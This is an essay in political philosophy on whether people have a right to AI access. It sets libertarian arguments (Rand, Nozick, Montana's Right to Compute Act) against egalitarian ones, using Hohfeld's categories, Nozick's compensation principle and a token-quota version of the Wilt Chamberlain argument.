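# Is access to AI a right? Libertarian and egalitarian positions on who may claim it

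## Kinds of right, and what access to AI consists of

Access to artificial intelligence (AI) means, in practice, being able to use a trained model for one's own tasks. A small number of companies own the strongest models and control the data centres that run them, and most people reach those models through a paid account or a limited free one. Whether anyone has a right to such access is a question for political philosophy, and the answers divide roughly between libertarians, who put individual liberty and private property first, and egalitarians, who consider equality the chief value of a just society. Their disagreement long predates computers, and most of its vocabulary comes from arguments about land, wages and taxes.

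In a simple case, a company owns a data centre and the AI model that runs in it, and a customer pays the company to keep the model working on her business all day. Her neighbour would find the model just as useful but cannot afford to use it at all. A libertarian will typically say that the neighbour may demand that nobody stop him from using a computer of his own or buying what the company is willing to sell him, but may not demand that anyone supply him. An egalitarian will typically say that he may demand social rules that do not leave him with so much less than the customer without good reason, even if other people have to give something up.

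### Claims and liberties

Both answers turn on what a right is, and the word covers several things. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1913), in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, complained that judges used "right" for quite different legal relations and slid from one to another in the middle of an argument. Two of his relations matter most here:

- A has a **claim** that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it.
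- A has a **liberty** to do something if and only if A has no duty not to do it. (Hohfeld's own word was "privilege".)

A landowner has a claim that a stranger stay off the land, because the stranger has a duty to stay off. The landowner also has a liberty to walk on the land, which means only that the landowner has no duty to stay off it. In the AI case, the customer has a claim because she has paid and the company now owes her the use of the model. The neighbour has liberties to write his own software, save up for a subscription, or ask the company for free use. None of these liberties gives the company a duty to him. The company's duty to the customer doesn't extend to him either, since a claim holds between particular parties.

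Hohfeld used a dish of shrimp salad to show that a person can be free to do something without having a claim that others not interfere. The salad's owners tell a man that he may eat it if he can, but that they don't promise to keep out of his way. He wrongs nobody by eating it, and nobody wrongs him if one of the owners grips the dish so tightly that he gets nothing. A free trial on the company's website could work in the same way. The neighbour does no wrong by using it, and if the company has promised nothing, it does him no wrong by shutting the trial down the next morning.

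In *Quinn v. Leathem*, the judge Lord Lindley reasoned from a man's liberty to deal with others to a general duty on everyone not to prevent him. Hohfeld called this a non sequitur. Whether other people should have such a duty is, he wrote, "ultimately a question of justice and policy", and somebody has to argue for it. The same mistake is still easy to make about AI. That no law forbids the neighbour to use AI does not mean that other people have a duty not to prevent him from using it.

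Ownership is a bundle of these relations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Rights* uses a computer as its example. The owner has a liberty to use the computer and a claim that others leave it alone. She also has powers to change who owes what to whom, by lending, selling or abandoning it, and an immunity, which means that others cannot cancel her claim. Each of these rights has limits. She has no liberty to break into someone else's system with the computer, and the state may be able to take it as evidence in a criminal case. The company holds a larger bundle of the same sort over its data centre. An egalitarian who wants the neighbour to have access could therefore propose limiting one right in the bundle without abolishing the company's property. For example, she might propose taxing the income from sales or restricting the company's liberty to turn buyers away.

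### Negative and positive rights

A negative right is a right that others not interfere, such as the right against assault. A positive right is a right to be provided with something, such as welfare assistance. Both are claims, because both put duties on other people. A bare liberty is neither, because it puts no duties on anyone else. The neighbour might have a liberty to use AI, a negative right that nobody block him, or a positive right that somebody supply him. Montana's Right to Compute Act protects a negative right by restricting what the state's government may do to limit people's use of computing resources. The phrase "Right to AI", which OpenAI has used, could by itself mean any of the three.

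People often defend the priority of negative rights by pointing out that positive claims require resources and can add up to more than there is. A million people can all respect the neighbour's negative right at the same time by leaving his laptop alone. But they cannot all use AI as much as the customer does if the data centre has room for only ten thousand customers like her.

Stephen Holmes and Cass Sunstein gave the standard reply in 1999, arguing that all rights are positive once they include a right to have the state enforce them. Courts and police cost money, and protecting people against assault may cost more than a welfare system. If a thief tries to copy the company's model, the company will expect the police to act, and the neighbour's taxes help pay for the police.

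This reply refutes the idea that negative rights are free and positive rights expensive, but it does not show that the company owes the neighbour anything. A libertarian can answer that the duty to leave people's property alone exists whether or not anyone pays to enforce it. But this answer raises a problem for libertarians too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Libertarianism* points out that they generally deny that receiving a benefit is enough to justify making someone pay for it, which makes compulsory payment even for basic policing hard for them to defend.

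### A guaranteed minimum and a ranking of shares

Arguments about access to AI often run together two questions: what each person must have, and how the whole should be divided.

A right concerns what each person is owed. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared rights to trumps because they override ordinary social aims such as raising national wealth. Robert Nozick, the best-known libertarian philosopher, held a strict version of this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he thought there are things nobody may do to a person even when doing them would make society better off overall. Few writers on human rights go that far. James Griffin, quoted in the same encyclopedia's entry *Human Rights*, describes such rights as "resistant to trade-offs, but not too resistant". On either view, if the neighbour had a right to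 an hour of AI a day, it would be wrong to take that hour from him just because the customer would make more money with it.

A distributive principle compares whole distributions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Egalitarianism* (2025) has a two-person example that fits the customer and the neighbour. Suppose she has 100 units of well-being and he has 1 under one set of rules, and they have 20 each under another. Utilitarians, who want the largest total, prefer the first, since 101 is more than 40. John Rawls's difference principle, which allows social and economic inequalities only if they most benefit the worst-off group, favours the second.

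In a third possibility, she has 400 and he has 21. The utilitarian switches to it, and so does a follower of the difference principle, because it gives the neighbour slightly more than the other two do. A strict egalitarian stays with 20 each. Someone who believes only that everybody has a right to 10 units rejects the rules that leave the neighbour with 1, and has no view about the other two.

None of the distributive principles guarantees the neighbour 10 units, or any other number. In a society so poor that the best anyone could do for him was 3, 3 would satisfy the difference principle. A minimum can also be fully met while the gap between the richest and the rest keeps growing. According to *Shaming Human Rights*, a review of the historian Samuel Moyn's book *Not Enough*, Moyn argues that such a gulf would be wrong even if everyone's basic needs and liberties were secure. A free basic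 AI account for every citizen might satisfy a believer in minimum rights without answering Moyn's objection.

The two kinds of principle also apply to different parties. A positive right requires someone who owes the duty, although some legal human rights do little more than declare a goal and make someone responsible for working towards it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Distributive Justice*, distributive principles guide a society's choice among laws and institutions, including the choice to keep the present ones. The neighbour could therefore have a sound complaint against his country's tax system but no claim against the company.

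### What the neighbour lacks

The term "AI" covers at least four things, which differ as property. Economists call a good rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its owner can keep others from using it.

Chips and electricity are rival goods. A server usually handles many people's requests together, but each request takes up memory and time, and when the machines are full the customer's work displaces somebody else's. A duty to give the neighbour compute, the processing capacity of those chips, would then require taking it from another user or having someone pay for more machines. When chips are idle, as some may be at night, serving him would cost little more than the electricity, and the company's objection would rest less on cost than on its claim to decide who uses its property. Chips and power stations also depend on metals, fuel and land that nobody made,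 which raises the further question of how anyone came to own those resources.

The model's weights, the numbers that make it up, are non-rival, meaning the neighbour can have a copy without depriving the company of its own. They are still excludable, because the company can keep the file on its own servers. A duty to publish the weights would leave the company with full use of its model but remove its power to charge for access, which is how it recovers the cost of training. Publication might also do the neighbour little good, because the largest models need several data-centre chips working together and he has a laptop.

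The customer buys the running service. Companies commonly meter it in tokens, pieces of text often shorter than a word, and count both what she sends and what the model writes back. The service combines a non-rival model with rival machines, and it also needs engineers to repair faults and support staff to answer complaints. A positive right to the service would require others to keep providing it, and someone would have to say whether that duty falls on the company, its staff or taxpayers.

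Skill in using AI differs from the other parts of access because nobody can transfer it and the company does not own it. If the neighbour cannot tell a good answer from a confident wrong one, a free account will help him less than it helps the customer. The economist Amartya Sen made the general point against Rawls that people differ in how well they can turn the same resources into real freedom to do things. Any duty here would be a duty to teach, and teachers' time, like chips, is a rival resource.

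### Self-ownership and the two families

The cases of the engineers and the teacher introduce self-ownership, on which many libertarian arguments rest. This is the view that each person has the same rights over their own body and labour that an owner has over a thing. In *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality*, the socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen (1986) described it as the claim that each person has, morally, all the rights over themselves that a slaveholder has in law over a slave. On this view, others may stop a person's arm from hitting them, but they may not use it without that person's consent, even when refusing is wrong.

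As Cohen reads him, Nozick rules out forced help, but does not discourage people from helping one another or deny that we may blame those who won't. The neighbour may ask an engineer to spend her evenings setting up a free service for him, and may think badly of her if she says no. Nozick extended the point to money, arguing that earnings represent labour, so taxing them for redistribution is morally on a par with forced labour.

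Cohen went on to reject full self-ownership, but he took its appeal seriously. He imagined that eye transplants were easy, and asked whether the state could hold a lottery among people with two good eyes and make the losers give one to the blind. He found that people on the left, who think good luck gives nobody a special title to wealth, hesitated when the luck was having good eyes. He thought this hesitation proves less than libertarians need, because a person's arm is connected to them in a way that no piece of land is connected to anybody. One can accept that the engineer owns her skill and still doubt that the company has an equally strong title to its data centre.

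Not everyone called a libertarian accepts full self-ownership. Peter Vallentyne's *Left-Libertarianism* (2012) defines libertarianism as a family of theories committed to it, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also counts many writers who accept only a weaker version. They weaken it partly because full self-ownership forbids gently pushing one innocent person to the ground to save ten lives. A libertarian who holds the weaker version could accept a small enforceable duty to help people in need. Other libertarians start from different premises, such as Friedrich Hayek's argument that no central planner can gather the knowledge that markets use.

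Libertarians also disagree about natural resources. Right-libertarians put weak limits, or none, on how much of them a person may come to own. Left-libertarians hold that the value of these resources belongs in some sense to everyone, so whoever owns the land under the data centre may owe the neighbour a payment. He would receive it as money and could spend it on anything he liked.

"Egalitarian" covers an equally wide range of views. Most contemporary political theorists believe that all people have equal moral worth, so that belief does not distinguish egalitarians. Egalitarians also usually care no less about basic liberties than other theorists do; Rawls ranked those liberties above his economic principles. Distributive egalitarians want people to have equal shares of something, but disagree about what it should be, such as resources, opportunities or welfare. They might accept the neighbour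 having no AI if he had enough of other things to compensate. Relational egalitarians want people to treat one another as equals, with nobody able to dominate or exploit anyone else. They would object if the customer were also the neighbour's landlord and used the model to draft leases that the neighbour had no means of checking, even if the two had the same income.

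## The libertarian case for freedom to compute and against a claim to be supplied

The usual libertarian argument that nobody has to supply others with AI is older than the technology. The novelist Ayn Rand, who influenced many American libertarians although she rejected the label, gave a blunt version of it. In *Man's Rights*, Rand (1963) took eight economic rights from the Democratic Party's 1960 platform, among them rights to a decent home, medical care and a good education, and asked of each one, "At whose expense?" She argued that people have to make these things, so if one person has a right to them, others must produce them whether they agree or not, which she called slave labour.

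Rand thought that a right protects what a person does without guaranteeing what he ends up with. In her example, the right to free speech stops the government from punishing a speaker but does not oblige anyone to give him a lecture hall, a radio station or a printing press. By the same reasoning, no one would be obliged to give him an AI account. Rand also held that only governments can censor, so if an AI company closed a user's account because it disliked his politics, he could at most complain of a broken contract.

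Robert Nozick (1974) reached the same conclusion in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He objected that rights to things like life or equal opportunity need a "substructure of things and materials and actions", and other people may already have rights over those. Each person has particular rights over particular things, such as a pencil or her own body, and may make agreements with others about them. Together these rights "fill the space of rights" and leave no room for a general right to be in some material condition. Someone who needs what others own has to win their cooperation. Nozick added that nobody has to supply you with a telephone so that you can reach an agreement with someone else.

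Applied to the neighbour, the argument runs as follows.

1. The neighbour can use AI only if people do certain work and somebody commits chips, electricity and a trained model to the purpose.
2. The workers own their labour, and the chips, electricity and model already belong to someone.
3. If these people do not agree to supply him, a state that enforced his right would have to make them work or take what belongs to them.
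4. Doing either violates their rights.
5. Nobody has a right that the state can enforce only by violating someone else's.
6. So the neighbour has no right to a supply of AI.

Premise 2 depends on whether the company acquired its chips and model justly. That is a large, separate question, and we assume for now that it did.

Premise 5, which is close to Rand's own wording, proves less than she wanted. If two supposed rights cannot both hold in full, at least one must be limited, but the premise does not establish which. If the neighbour does have a right to an hour of AI a day, then the company's property never included a right to refuse him that hour, and making it comply violates nothing. Nozick himself thought that property has limits of this kind. He wrote that his property rights in his knife let him leave it where he likes, but not in your chest. An egalitarian can propose a duty to pay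 for the neighbour's hour as another such limit.

Nozick considered this possibility. He described a "reverse" theory, which would start from general rights to be in a certain condition and let property rights cover whatever was left, but he knew of no serious attempt to work it out. An opponent doesn't have to go that far, since she can give some weight to both kinds of right. Nozick put property first because he thought things come into the world already held, by the people who made them or under agreements about who will hold them, rather than as an unowned stock for society to distribute. This argument is persuasive about an engineer's work, but less so about the copper and land that the data centre uses.

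### Courts and police cost money too

The best-known objection to the argument is that premise 1 is true of every right, including the company's. Holmes and Sunstein hold that all enforced rights are positive, which follows almost immediately from their definition of a right. Tom Palmer of the libertarian Cato Institute, in his 1999 review of their book *The Cost of Rights*, quotes them as saying that an interest becomes a right when an effective legal system uses collective resources to defend it. By this definition, even a prisoner's right not to be tortured is positive, because protecting him requires salaried doctors who visit the prison and can testify at a trial.

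Some people outside the left agree that negative liberties also need government enforcement. *Rights and costs* (Farrell, 2004) praised the law professor Eugene Volokh for arguing this, although it was awkward for his own politics.

Libertarians usually answer that a duty exists whether or not anyone pays to enforce it, so the distinction does not depend on cost. The philosopher Max Hocutt, reviewing a later book by Sunstein, based it on whether a duty requires people to act or to refrain from acting. Everyone in the country can respect the company's right to its model by doing nothing, but the neighbour gets AI only if someone acts to provide it.

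Palmer also argued that the definition defeats itself. It implies that prison guards have a duty not to torture only if some tax-funded official will punish them for it. That official has a duty to punish them only if somebody above will punish her for failing, and so on without end. No country has an infinite chain of supervisors, so nobody would have any rights. Holmes and Sunstein could avoid the regress by having officials, judges, voters and newspapers check one another. But their definition would still imply that prisoners have no right against torture in a country where nobody will ever be punished for it, when in fact torture violates their rights there too.

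The two sides disagree partly because they are describing different kinds of rights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nozick's rights exist before any government and provide a standard for judging governments. Holmes and Sunstein set moral rights aside and wrote about legal ones. Sunstein later argued that property rights "do not exist without law", a passage that Hocutt's *Sunstein on Rights* quotes and disputes. Sunstein's statement is plainly true of a registered patent, but he and Nozick disagree about whether it is true of a person's claim to the table she built.

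Libertarians who accept taxes to pay for policing cannot object to a right to AI merely because it would also take tax money.

But the point does not help people who want a right to AI. In *The Cost of Rights*, Holmes and Sunstein (1999) also criticised liberals for ignoring that money spent on some rights cannot go to others that may be more valuable. A right to AI would compete for money with legal aid and hospitals. *Rights Costs* (2000), a law journal review of the book, likewise describes it as faulting both camps.

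### Taxes and forced labour

Premise 3, which contains Rand's charge of slave labour, is the easiest to doubt. Governments mostly meet positive rights by hiring people. In the United States, a poor defendant facing a serious criminal charge has a right to a lawyer, and the state usually provides one by paying lawyers who could have taken other work. A state that wanted the neighbour to have AI could likewise buy him an account at the market price. The company's engineers would do the same jobs for the same pay, so any coercion would fall on the taxpayers who fund the account.

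Nozick's claim that taxing earnings is "on a par with forced labor" is meant to fill this gap. Suppose the customer pays five hours' wages a week in tax to fund other people's AI accounts. Most people would object if the state made her work five extra hours a week for the needy. Nozick asks why they do not object when it takes what she earned in five hours.

Unlike a forced labourer, a taxed worker can choose her work. Nozick replied that systems of forced labour could also vary in the choice they allow, with one assigning a single task, another offering a choice of two, and so on. The worker could also avoid the tax by earning only enough for her basic needs, if the tax exempts that much. Nozick replied that she is still being forced, because other people have deliberately used threats to limit her options to paying the tax or living at subsistence.

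His comparison of two kinds of pleasure is harder to answer. One man likes sunsets, which are free. Another likes films and works extra hours to buy tickets. The state would not make the first man spend his evenings working for the needy, so why may it take part of what the second man earns in those extra hours? The tax seems to burden him just for having tastes that cost money.

A tax on what people could earn, whether or not they earn it, would treat the two men alike. But it would be much closer to forced labour, since a talented sunset-watcher would have to take a job to pay it. The income tax treats them differently because it leaves each free to stop working. This freedom weakens the comparison with forced labour, though it does not make the tax fair to the film-lover.

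Other critics say Nozick assumed what he needed to prove. *Taxation, Forced Labor, and Theft* lists several, including Will Kymlicka and Michael Otsuka, who think his argument presupposes that people own the part of their earnings that goes in tax. According to the article, forcing someone to work and stealing from her are different offences, so Nozick's argument need not be about theft. Still, if a fifth of the customer's wage was never hers, it is hard to see how collecting it amounts to taking a fifth of her working day.

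Nozick qualified the slogan in a footnote, saying he was unsure whether his arguments show that such taxation is a kind of forced labour or only that the two are very similar. He also said that a fuller discussion would have to extend the argument to interest and business profits. He did not extend it, although he soon afterwards listed the seizure of profits among the ways of appropriating other people's actions.

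This matters for AI because a tax to fund access might well fall on the company's profits. A company has no free time to lose, so taxing it forces nobody to work. Its shareholders can reply that they bought their shares with money they had worked for, but that is a complaint about the state taking their property, which brings the argument back to premise 2 and the question of who owns what.

Nozick later changed his mind about some of this. According to Salsman, he amended his view of taxation as forced labour and came to support inheritance taxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* quotes him as saying that he had expressed reservations about "some of the views" in the earlier book.

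### Who would have the duty

The philosopher Onora O'Neill raised another difficulty, which does not depend on property rights. Her 1996 book *Towards Justice and Virtue* contrasts rights against interference with rights to goods and services. Everyone has a duty not to assault others, so anyone who is assaulted has been wronged by the attacker. But suppose a person had a right to AI and nobody gave him access. He might blame the AI company, its competitors, the chip maker, his government or the customer who bought up the spare capacity. Until some institution assigns the duty to provide access, none of them has clearly failed in a duty to him, and O'Neill doubted that such a claim is yet a right.

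She did not conclude that nobody has to help him. She drew on the tradition of Immanuel Kant, in which people have real duties to help others but some freedom to choose whom and how. An engineer who spends her weekends teaching pensioners to use AI is doing her share, and the neighbour cannot complain that she chose them over him. Libertarians can accept duties like this as long as nobody enforces them. Vallentyne's *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice* quotes Nozick's description of political philosophy as mainly about what behaviour people may legitimately enforce.

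The obvious reply to O'Neill is that legislation can assign the duty. If a law ordered a ministry to provide every adult with an account by a certain date, the neighbour would know whom to sue. O'Neill could accept such a law, since her complaint was about rights that people declare before any such arrangement exists. Rand and Nozick would still have to reject it, because the ministry would need other people's money to provide the accounts.

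Defenders of social rights also argue that duties can exist before the law does. *Range of Social Human Rights*, which aims to refute the objection that such rights come only with unspecified duties, discusses this argument in terms of a right to just institutions. If people have that right, those who could help set up the institution may already have a duty to do so. Henry Shue went further and denied that rights divide neatly into negative and positive ones. But someone still has to show that access to AI is important enough to call for an institution.

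O'Neill's objection is a good test of government announcements. A government that proclaims a right to AI without saying who must provide what has given the neighbour encouragement but nothing he can claim. Cruft, in *Human rights as rights*, describes how worries about social and economic rights can tempt people to call any weighty consideration about an individual a "human right", even when it is not a right at all, and he finds some reason to resist this temptation.

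### What Montana's law protects

In April 2025 Montana enacted a version of the negative right that libertarians do accept.

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) begins with a finding that the state constitution's guarantees of property and free expression also embody "a fundamental right to own and make use of technological tools". Supporters therefore see the Act as recognising a right that people already had. Taylor Barkley takes this view in the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025), comparing the right to compute to the right to free speech, which applied to the internet before anyone had imagined it. Nozick also held that rights come before governments.

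The main clause covers government actions that restrict people's ability to "privately own or make use of computational resources for lawful purposes". The government must limit these to what is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". American lawyers call this kind of test strict scrutiny. If a Montana town banned people from running AI models at home to protect the electricity supply, it would have to show that its concern was of the highest order and that a less restrictive rule, such as a limit on power use at peak hours, would not be enough.

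The words "for lawful purposes" are open to argument, because the legislature could make a purpose illegal and the state could then say that the test does not apply to computing for that purpose. On Barkley's reading, the state may punish harmful conduct but should not ban tools in advance. Courts would have to decide whether a given law punishes conduct or bans a tool.

The Act also lists interests that count as compelling: requiring a risk policy for critical infrastructure that AI controls, dealing with deception and fraud, protecting people (especially minors) from those who knowingly spread harmful deepfakes, and stopping nuisances that data-centre buildings cause. The list is open-ended, so the state could argue for others. The preamble even mentions industry leaders' concern that some uses of powerful computing may pose a high risk to public health and safety.

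The infrastructure rule is mild. A company that uses AI to control a critical facility must have a reasonable risk management policy, but it may write the policy after deploying the system. An earlier version of the bill's title referred to "shutdown capabilities" instead. Ordinary chatbots fall outside the definition of critical AI if they come with a policy against generating unlawful content.

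A separate clause preserves intellectual property, including patents, copyrights and trade secrets, so the Act does not help the neighbour copy the company's model weights onto his own machine. Without that clause, he might have argued that copying them was just a use of his own computer.

Most of the Act's limits come from its definitions. "Computational resources" covers nearly anything that processes information, including analogue devices, software and online services, but a "government action" is a measure by a state or local body that restricts the use of these resources by their "owner or invitees". The Act does not change federal law. Private companies are not government entities, and the Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025) accordingly places the main clause in a chapter on state agency actions affecting private property.

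If the company and its customer were in Montana, the Act would protect them both. The company owns the data centre and has invited the customer to use it, so a state rule that cut her off would probably have to pass the test. The Act would also protect the neighbour's use of his own laptop, but if he had none, it would not require anyone to lend or sell him one. He also could not use the Act against the company if it refused to serve him, doubled its prices or closed his account. At best, he might benefit indirectly if fewer restrictions led to more data centres and cheaper AI.

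Groups that lobbied for similar laws openly said they wanted to protect businesses and investors. NetChoice (2026), a trade association of internet businesses, said New Hampshire's bill would attract entrepreneurs and investors. The Reason Foundation's *New Hampshire House Bill 1124 would guarantee the "Right to Compute"* (2026) described it as a right for innovators, who could use it against data-centre moratoriums and discriminatory energy rules. The foundation also wanted to stop towns from approving a data centre and later calling it a nuisance. Everyone would have the same legal right, but it would be much more useful to someone who has a data centre.

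Barkley's broader justification was that access to computing increasingly determines who can participate fully in economic, civic and intellectual life. If so, the neighbour is missing something important, and a law that only restrains the government leaves him without it. A consistent libertarian will reply, as Rand did about food, that the importance of a good does not create a duty to supply it.

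New Hampshire's bill did not become law. Citizens Count's *Protect right to own and use computing resources* (2026) records a House vote on 11 March 2026, a Senate vote on 14 May, and an outcome of interim study, which means legislators may examine the idea further.

The latest text of the Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* (House Bill 392) is the amended version that the House Technology and Innovation Committee reported, one stage short of passage by the House. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the 2025–2026 session ends.

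Unlike Montana's law, it expressly protects developing and deploying computational resources as well as possessing and using them. It also differs in that it binds state agencies and local governments but excludes the General Assembly from its definition of a state agency, so the legislature could still pass its own restrictions. Like Montana's Act, it preserves intellectual property and does not require anyone to supply anything.

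### Forbidding the most capable models

A right to use one's own computer does not include a right to hurt people with it. The harder case is running a model that probably won't hurt anyone but might, for instance by helping a user make a weapon.

Nozick admitted that risk is a serious problem for theories like his. If stealing a pin violates someone's rights, no harm is too small to count, so it is hard to derive from the theory how small a chance of harm must be to be acceptable. Forbidding every action with some risk would forbid nearly everything. He considered letting people take risks if they compensate whoever gets hurt, but some risk-takers could never pay.

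Nozick's main example is an epileptic who wants to drive. The man might drive all his life and never hit anyone. Other people may still forbid him to drive for their own safety, but the ban disadvantages him in a society that depends on cars, and taxis cost money. Nozick's Principle of Compensation requires those who forbid an action that only might harm others to compensate the people whom the ban disadvantages. He answered the objection that people either have a right to forbid something or don't by arguing that they may have the right only on condition that they pay.

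The principle is narrow. If a man insists on playing Russian roulette with you as the target, you owe him nothing for stopping him. A factory's neighbours also owe nothing to a manufacturer they stop from using an efficient but dangerous process, if he has other ways to make a profit. Nozick explained this by measuring disadvantage against the normal situation, rather than against what the person would have had without the ban. He thought the manufacturer might have a claim if the dangerous process were his only way to earn a living. Compensation also covers only the disadvantage, so the epileptic could ask for help with taxi fares but not for the price he might have demanded to stay off the roads.

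Suppose a government forbids everyone to use models above some level of capability. The company loses its most profitable product but can still sell weaker ones, so, like the manufacturer, it gets nothing. The customer loses her best tool, but so do her competitors, so her position is no worse than normal and she probably gets nothing either.

A licensing system could have a different result. If large firms could use the strongest models but the customer could not get a licence, she would fall behind what had become normal in her trade. She could then ask for something like the taxi fare, perhaps the cost of paying a licensed firm to do the work. Her claim would grow as more people used these models, just as driving is a normal part of life only where most people drive. The principle would not apply to a rule that only required developers to report what they were training, because that rule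 would forbid nothing.

Nozick's principle also differs from Montana's test in that it allows the state to forbid an activity and compensate the people affected. Under the Montana test, people affected by a restriction that passes get nothing from the Act, and the state cannot impose a restriction that fails. According to *On the Rightful Deprivation of Rights*, the law routinely compensates people for justified deprivations of property but not of other rights. Montana's legislators based the right to compute on both property and free expression, so a lawyer seeking compensation for a client would have to decide which of the two the state had taken.

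Barkley's rule of punishing conduct and leaving tools alone is weakest for harms as large as an engineered epidemic, because nobody could compensate the victims and punishing the culprit would not help them. Nozick's principle would permit a ban, but it does not specify how likely the disaster must be before a ban is justified, so libertarians who accept the principle can still disagree about any particular model. Nozick was "not completely comfortable" using a principle whose details he had not worked out.

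Nozick still used this principle to explain how a minimal state could provide police protection to people who had not paid for it. The state stops individuals from enforcing their own rights by unreliable methods, such as consulting tea leaves. Because the ban leaves them less able to defend themselves, the state has to compensate them, and Nozick thought the cheapest way was to provide protective services. So even in his theory, a person can have a claim to be supplied with something in kind if the state has taken away his means of supplying himself.

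The same reasoning could apply if the state banned people from running powerful models at home because some would misuse them. A supervised account that did the same work might be suitable compensation for those who had come to depend on such models. The neighbour, whose laptop cannot run the largest models, would lose nothing from the ban and so would have no claim to compensation. But if the ban also covered a small free model that he used to earn his living, even a follower of Nozick should take seriously his claim to a replacement.

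## Entitlement theory against patterned shares of AI

The libertarian argument against a right to AI assumes that the chips, electricity and model already belong to someone. Nozick's entitlement theory is a general account of what makes such ownership just. On this theory, a person's title to a thing depends on how they came to have it, not on the size of their share compared with other people's.

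The theory has three principles. The principle of justice in acquisition governs how someone may come to own a thing that nobody owned before. The principle of justice in transfer governs how the thing may pass to somebody else, for instance by sale or gift. The principle of rectification governs what should happen when people have broken either of the others, as thieves do. Leaving past wrongs aside, Nozick defined a just holding recursively, which means that the definition applies again to its own results:

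- Whoever justly acquires an unowned thing is entitled to it.
- Whoever receives a thing by just transfer from someone entitled to it is entitled to it.
- Nobody is entitled to anything except by repeated use of these two rules.

To check a company's title to a chip, one would trace the chip back through the firm that sold it and the factory that made it to the mines that supplied the metal. If every step was just, the company owns the chip, even if it owns half the chips in the world. Nozick held that a just transfer of a just holding gives another just holding, in the same way that a valid inference from true premises gives a true conclusion.

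Nozick called each principle a complicated truth and did not try to state it in full. Cohen thought this committed Nozick to an absurd result. Suppose a rolling pin rolls out of one kitchen and downhill into another, whose owner innocently takes it for one he had lost. Nobody has acted unjustly, but the pin is still not his. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Nozick never said the absence of injustice was enough to give someone a title, and that passing on a title presumably takes an informed and voluntary act. Similarly, if a billing error credited one customer's AI tokens to another, they would still belong to the first customer. But the encyclopedia admits that Nozick never explained why any particular process can give someone a title.

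### Historical, end-state and patterned principles

The encyclopedia illustrates Nozick's complaint about rival theories with three possible distributions of income among three people.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution 1 | 12 | 10 | 9 |
| Distribution 2 | 4 | 22 | 13 |
| Distribution 3 | 20 | 8 | 8 |

Utilitarians choose distribution 2, which has the largest total. Egalitarians choose distribution 1 because it is the most equal, and followers of Rawls's difference principle choose it because its lowest income is the highest of the three. Now suppose that in distribution 2, A is B's slave and C is the overseer. In distribution 1, A is partly free but works for the others in slave-like conditions for one week a month. A is fully free only in distribution 3. Most people would then prefer distribution 3, but they could not have known this from the table.

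This is a good objection to anyone who judges by the numbers alone. It has less force against Rawls, who ranked basic liberties above his economic principles and so would have ruled out slavery before comparing incomes.

Nozick's terms for different kinds of principle overlap, so it helps to have an example of each:

- An **end-state** principle needs only the present figures. "Everyone should have the same number of tokens" is one.
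- A **patterned** principle makes shares follow some feature of people, such as need. A city might give more tokens to blind residents who use AI to describe their surroundings.
- A principle can be both **historical** and patterned. If people received tokens in proportion to how much of their writing had gone into training the model, their shares would depend on the past but still follow one feature.
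- The entitlement theory is historical and **unpatterned**. One woman has tokens because she bought them with her wages, another because her aunt gave her some, and a third because she won a raffle. No single feature explains all three holdings.

Nozick sometimes used "patterned" for end-state principles as well, and he directed his most famous argument against both.

### Wilt Chamberlain and the tutoring program

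Nozick let his readers start from whatever distribution they thought just, such as equal shares for everyone. Wilt Chamberlain, a basketball star of the time, then signs a contract with a team, and each spectator drops 25 cents into a box with his name on it. A million people come during the season, and he ends up with $250,000, far more than anyone else has. The spectators owned their money and chose to spend it on him, and the people who stayed at home have as much as before. Nozick asked how the new distribution could be unjust.

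*Wilt Chamberlain Redux* (Rodgers and Rodgers 2017) discusses in detail two challenges that the philosopher Eric Mack finds in the story. The first is to explain how harmless exchanges could make a just society unjust. Pointing out that the shares are no longer equal does not explain this, because whether they have to stay equal is the point in dispute. The second is that the state breaks a promise if it interferes with people because of what they did with shares they were supposedly entitled to. Hillel Steiner, a left-libertarian, joked that patterned theories "create rights to interfere with the rights that they have created".

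The encyclopedia considers it a misreading, though a common one, to take Nozick as arguing only that liberty upsets patterns and matters more than they do. That argument would persuade only people who already rank liberty first. Nozick invited the misreading by writing that no pattern can last without "continuous interference with people's lives". The writer Julian Sanchez (2011) notes that this remark has little force without the separate claim that just transfers from a just starting point always produce a just result. If part of the $250,000 was never Chamberlain's, the state does not wrong him by collecting that part, however often it must.

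The same story can be told with tokens. Suppose a city gives each of its million residents a monthly quota of 1,000,000 tokens and lets them give tokens away, much as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested that people might resell shares of compute. One resident has written an excellent tutoring program, and 400,000 people each give her 10,000 tokens, or 1% of their quota, to use it. She receives 4 billion tokens and, with her own quota, holds 4,001 equal shares. Her customers wanted the tutoring and each have 990,000 tokens left, while residents who did not want it still have their full 1,000,000.

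It is hard to say at which step injustice entered. The quotas were assumed to be just. The first gift left the developer with 1,010,000 tokens and the giver with 990,000, which hardly seems like an injustice, and the 300,000th gift was the same size and just as freely given. A strict egalitarian has to say either that the first gift was unjust or that the gifts became unjust only in combination.

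Restoring equality would also be difficult. If the city took the 4 billion tokens and divided them among all the residents, each would get 4,000. The neighbour would then have 1,004,000 and the customer only 994,000. To make everyone equal, the city would have to return 10,000 tokens to each customer. The developer would then have taught 400,000 people for nothing, and she would probably not do it again.

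The city could ban gifts instead, but then a student could not lend tokens to a friend who had run out the night before an exam. Even a ban wouldn't keep holdings equal, because, as Mack points out, patterns also break when some people save and others spend. If the customer uses up her quota by the third of the month and the neighbour saves his, strict equality would require the city to give her half of his tokens.

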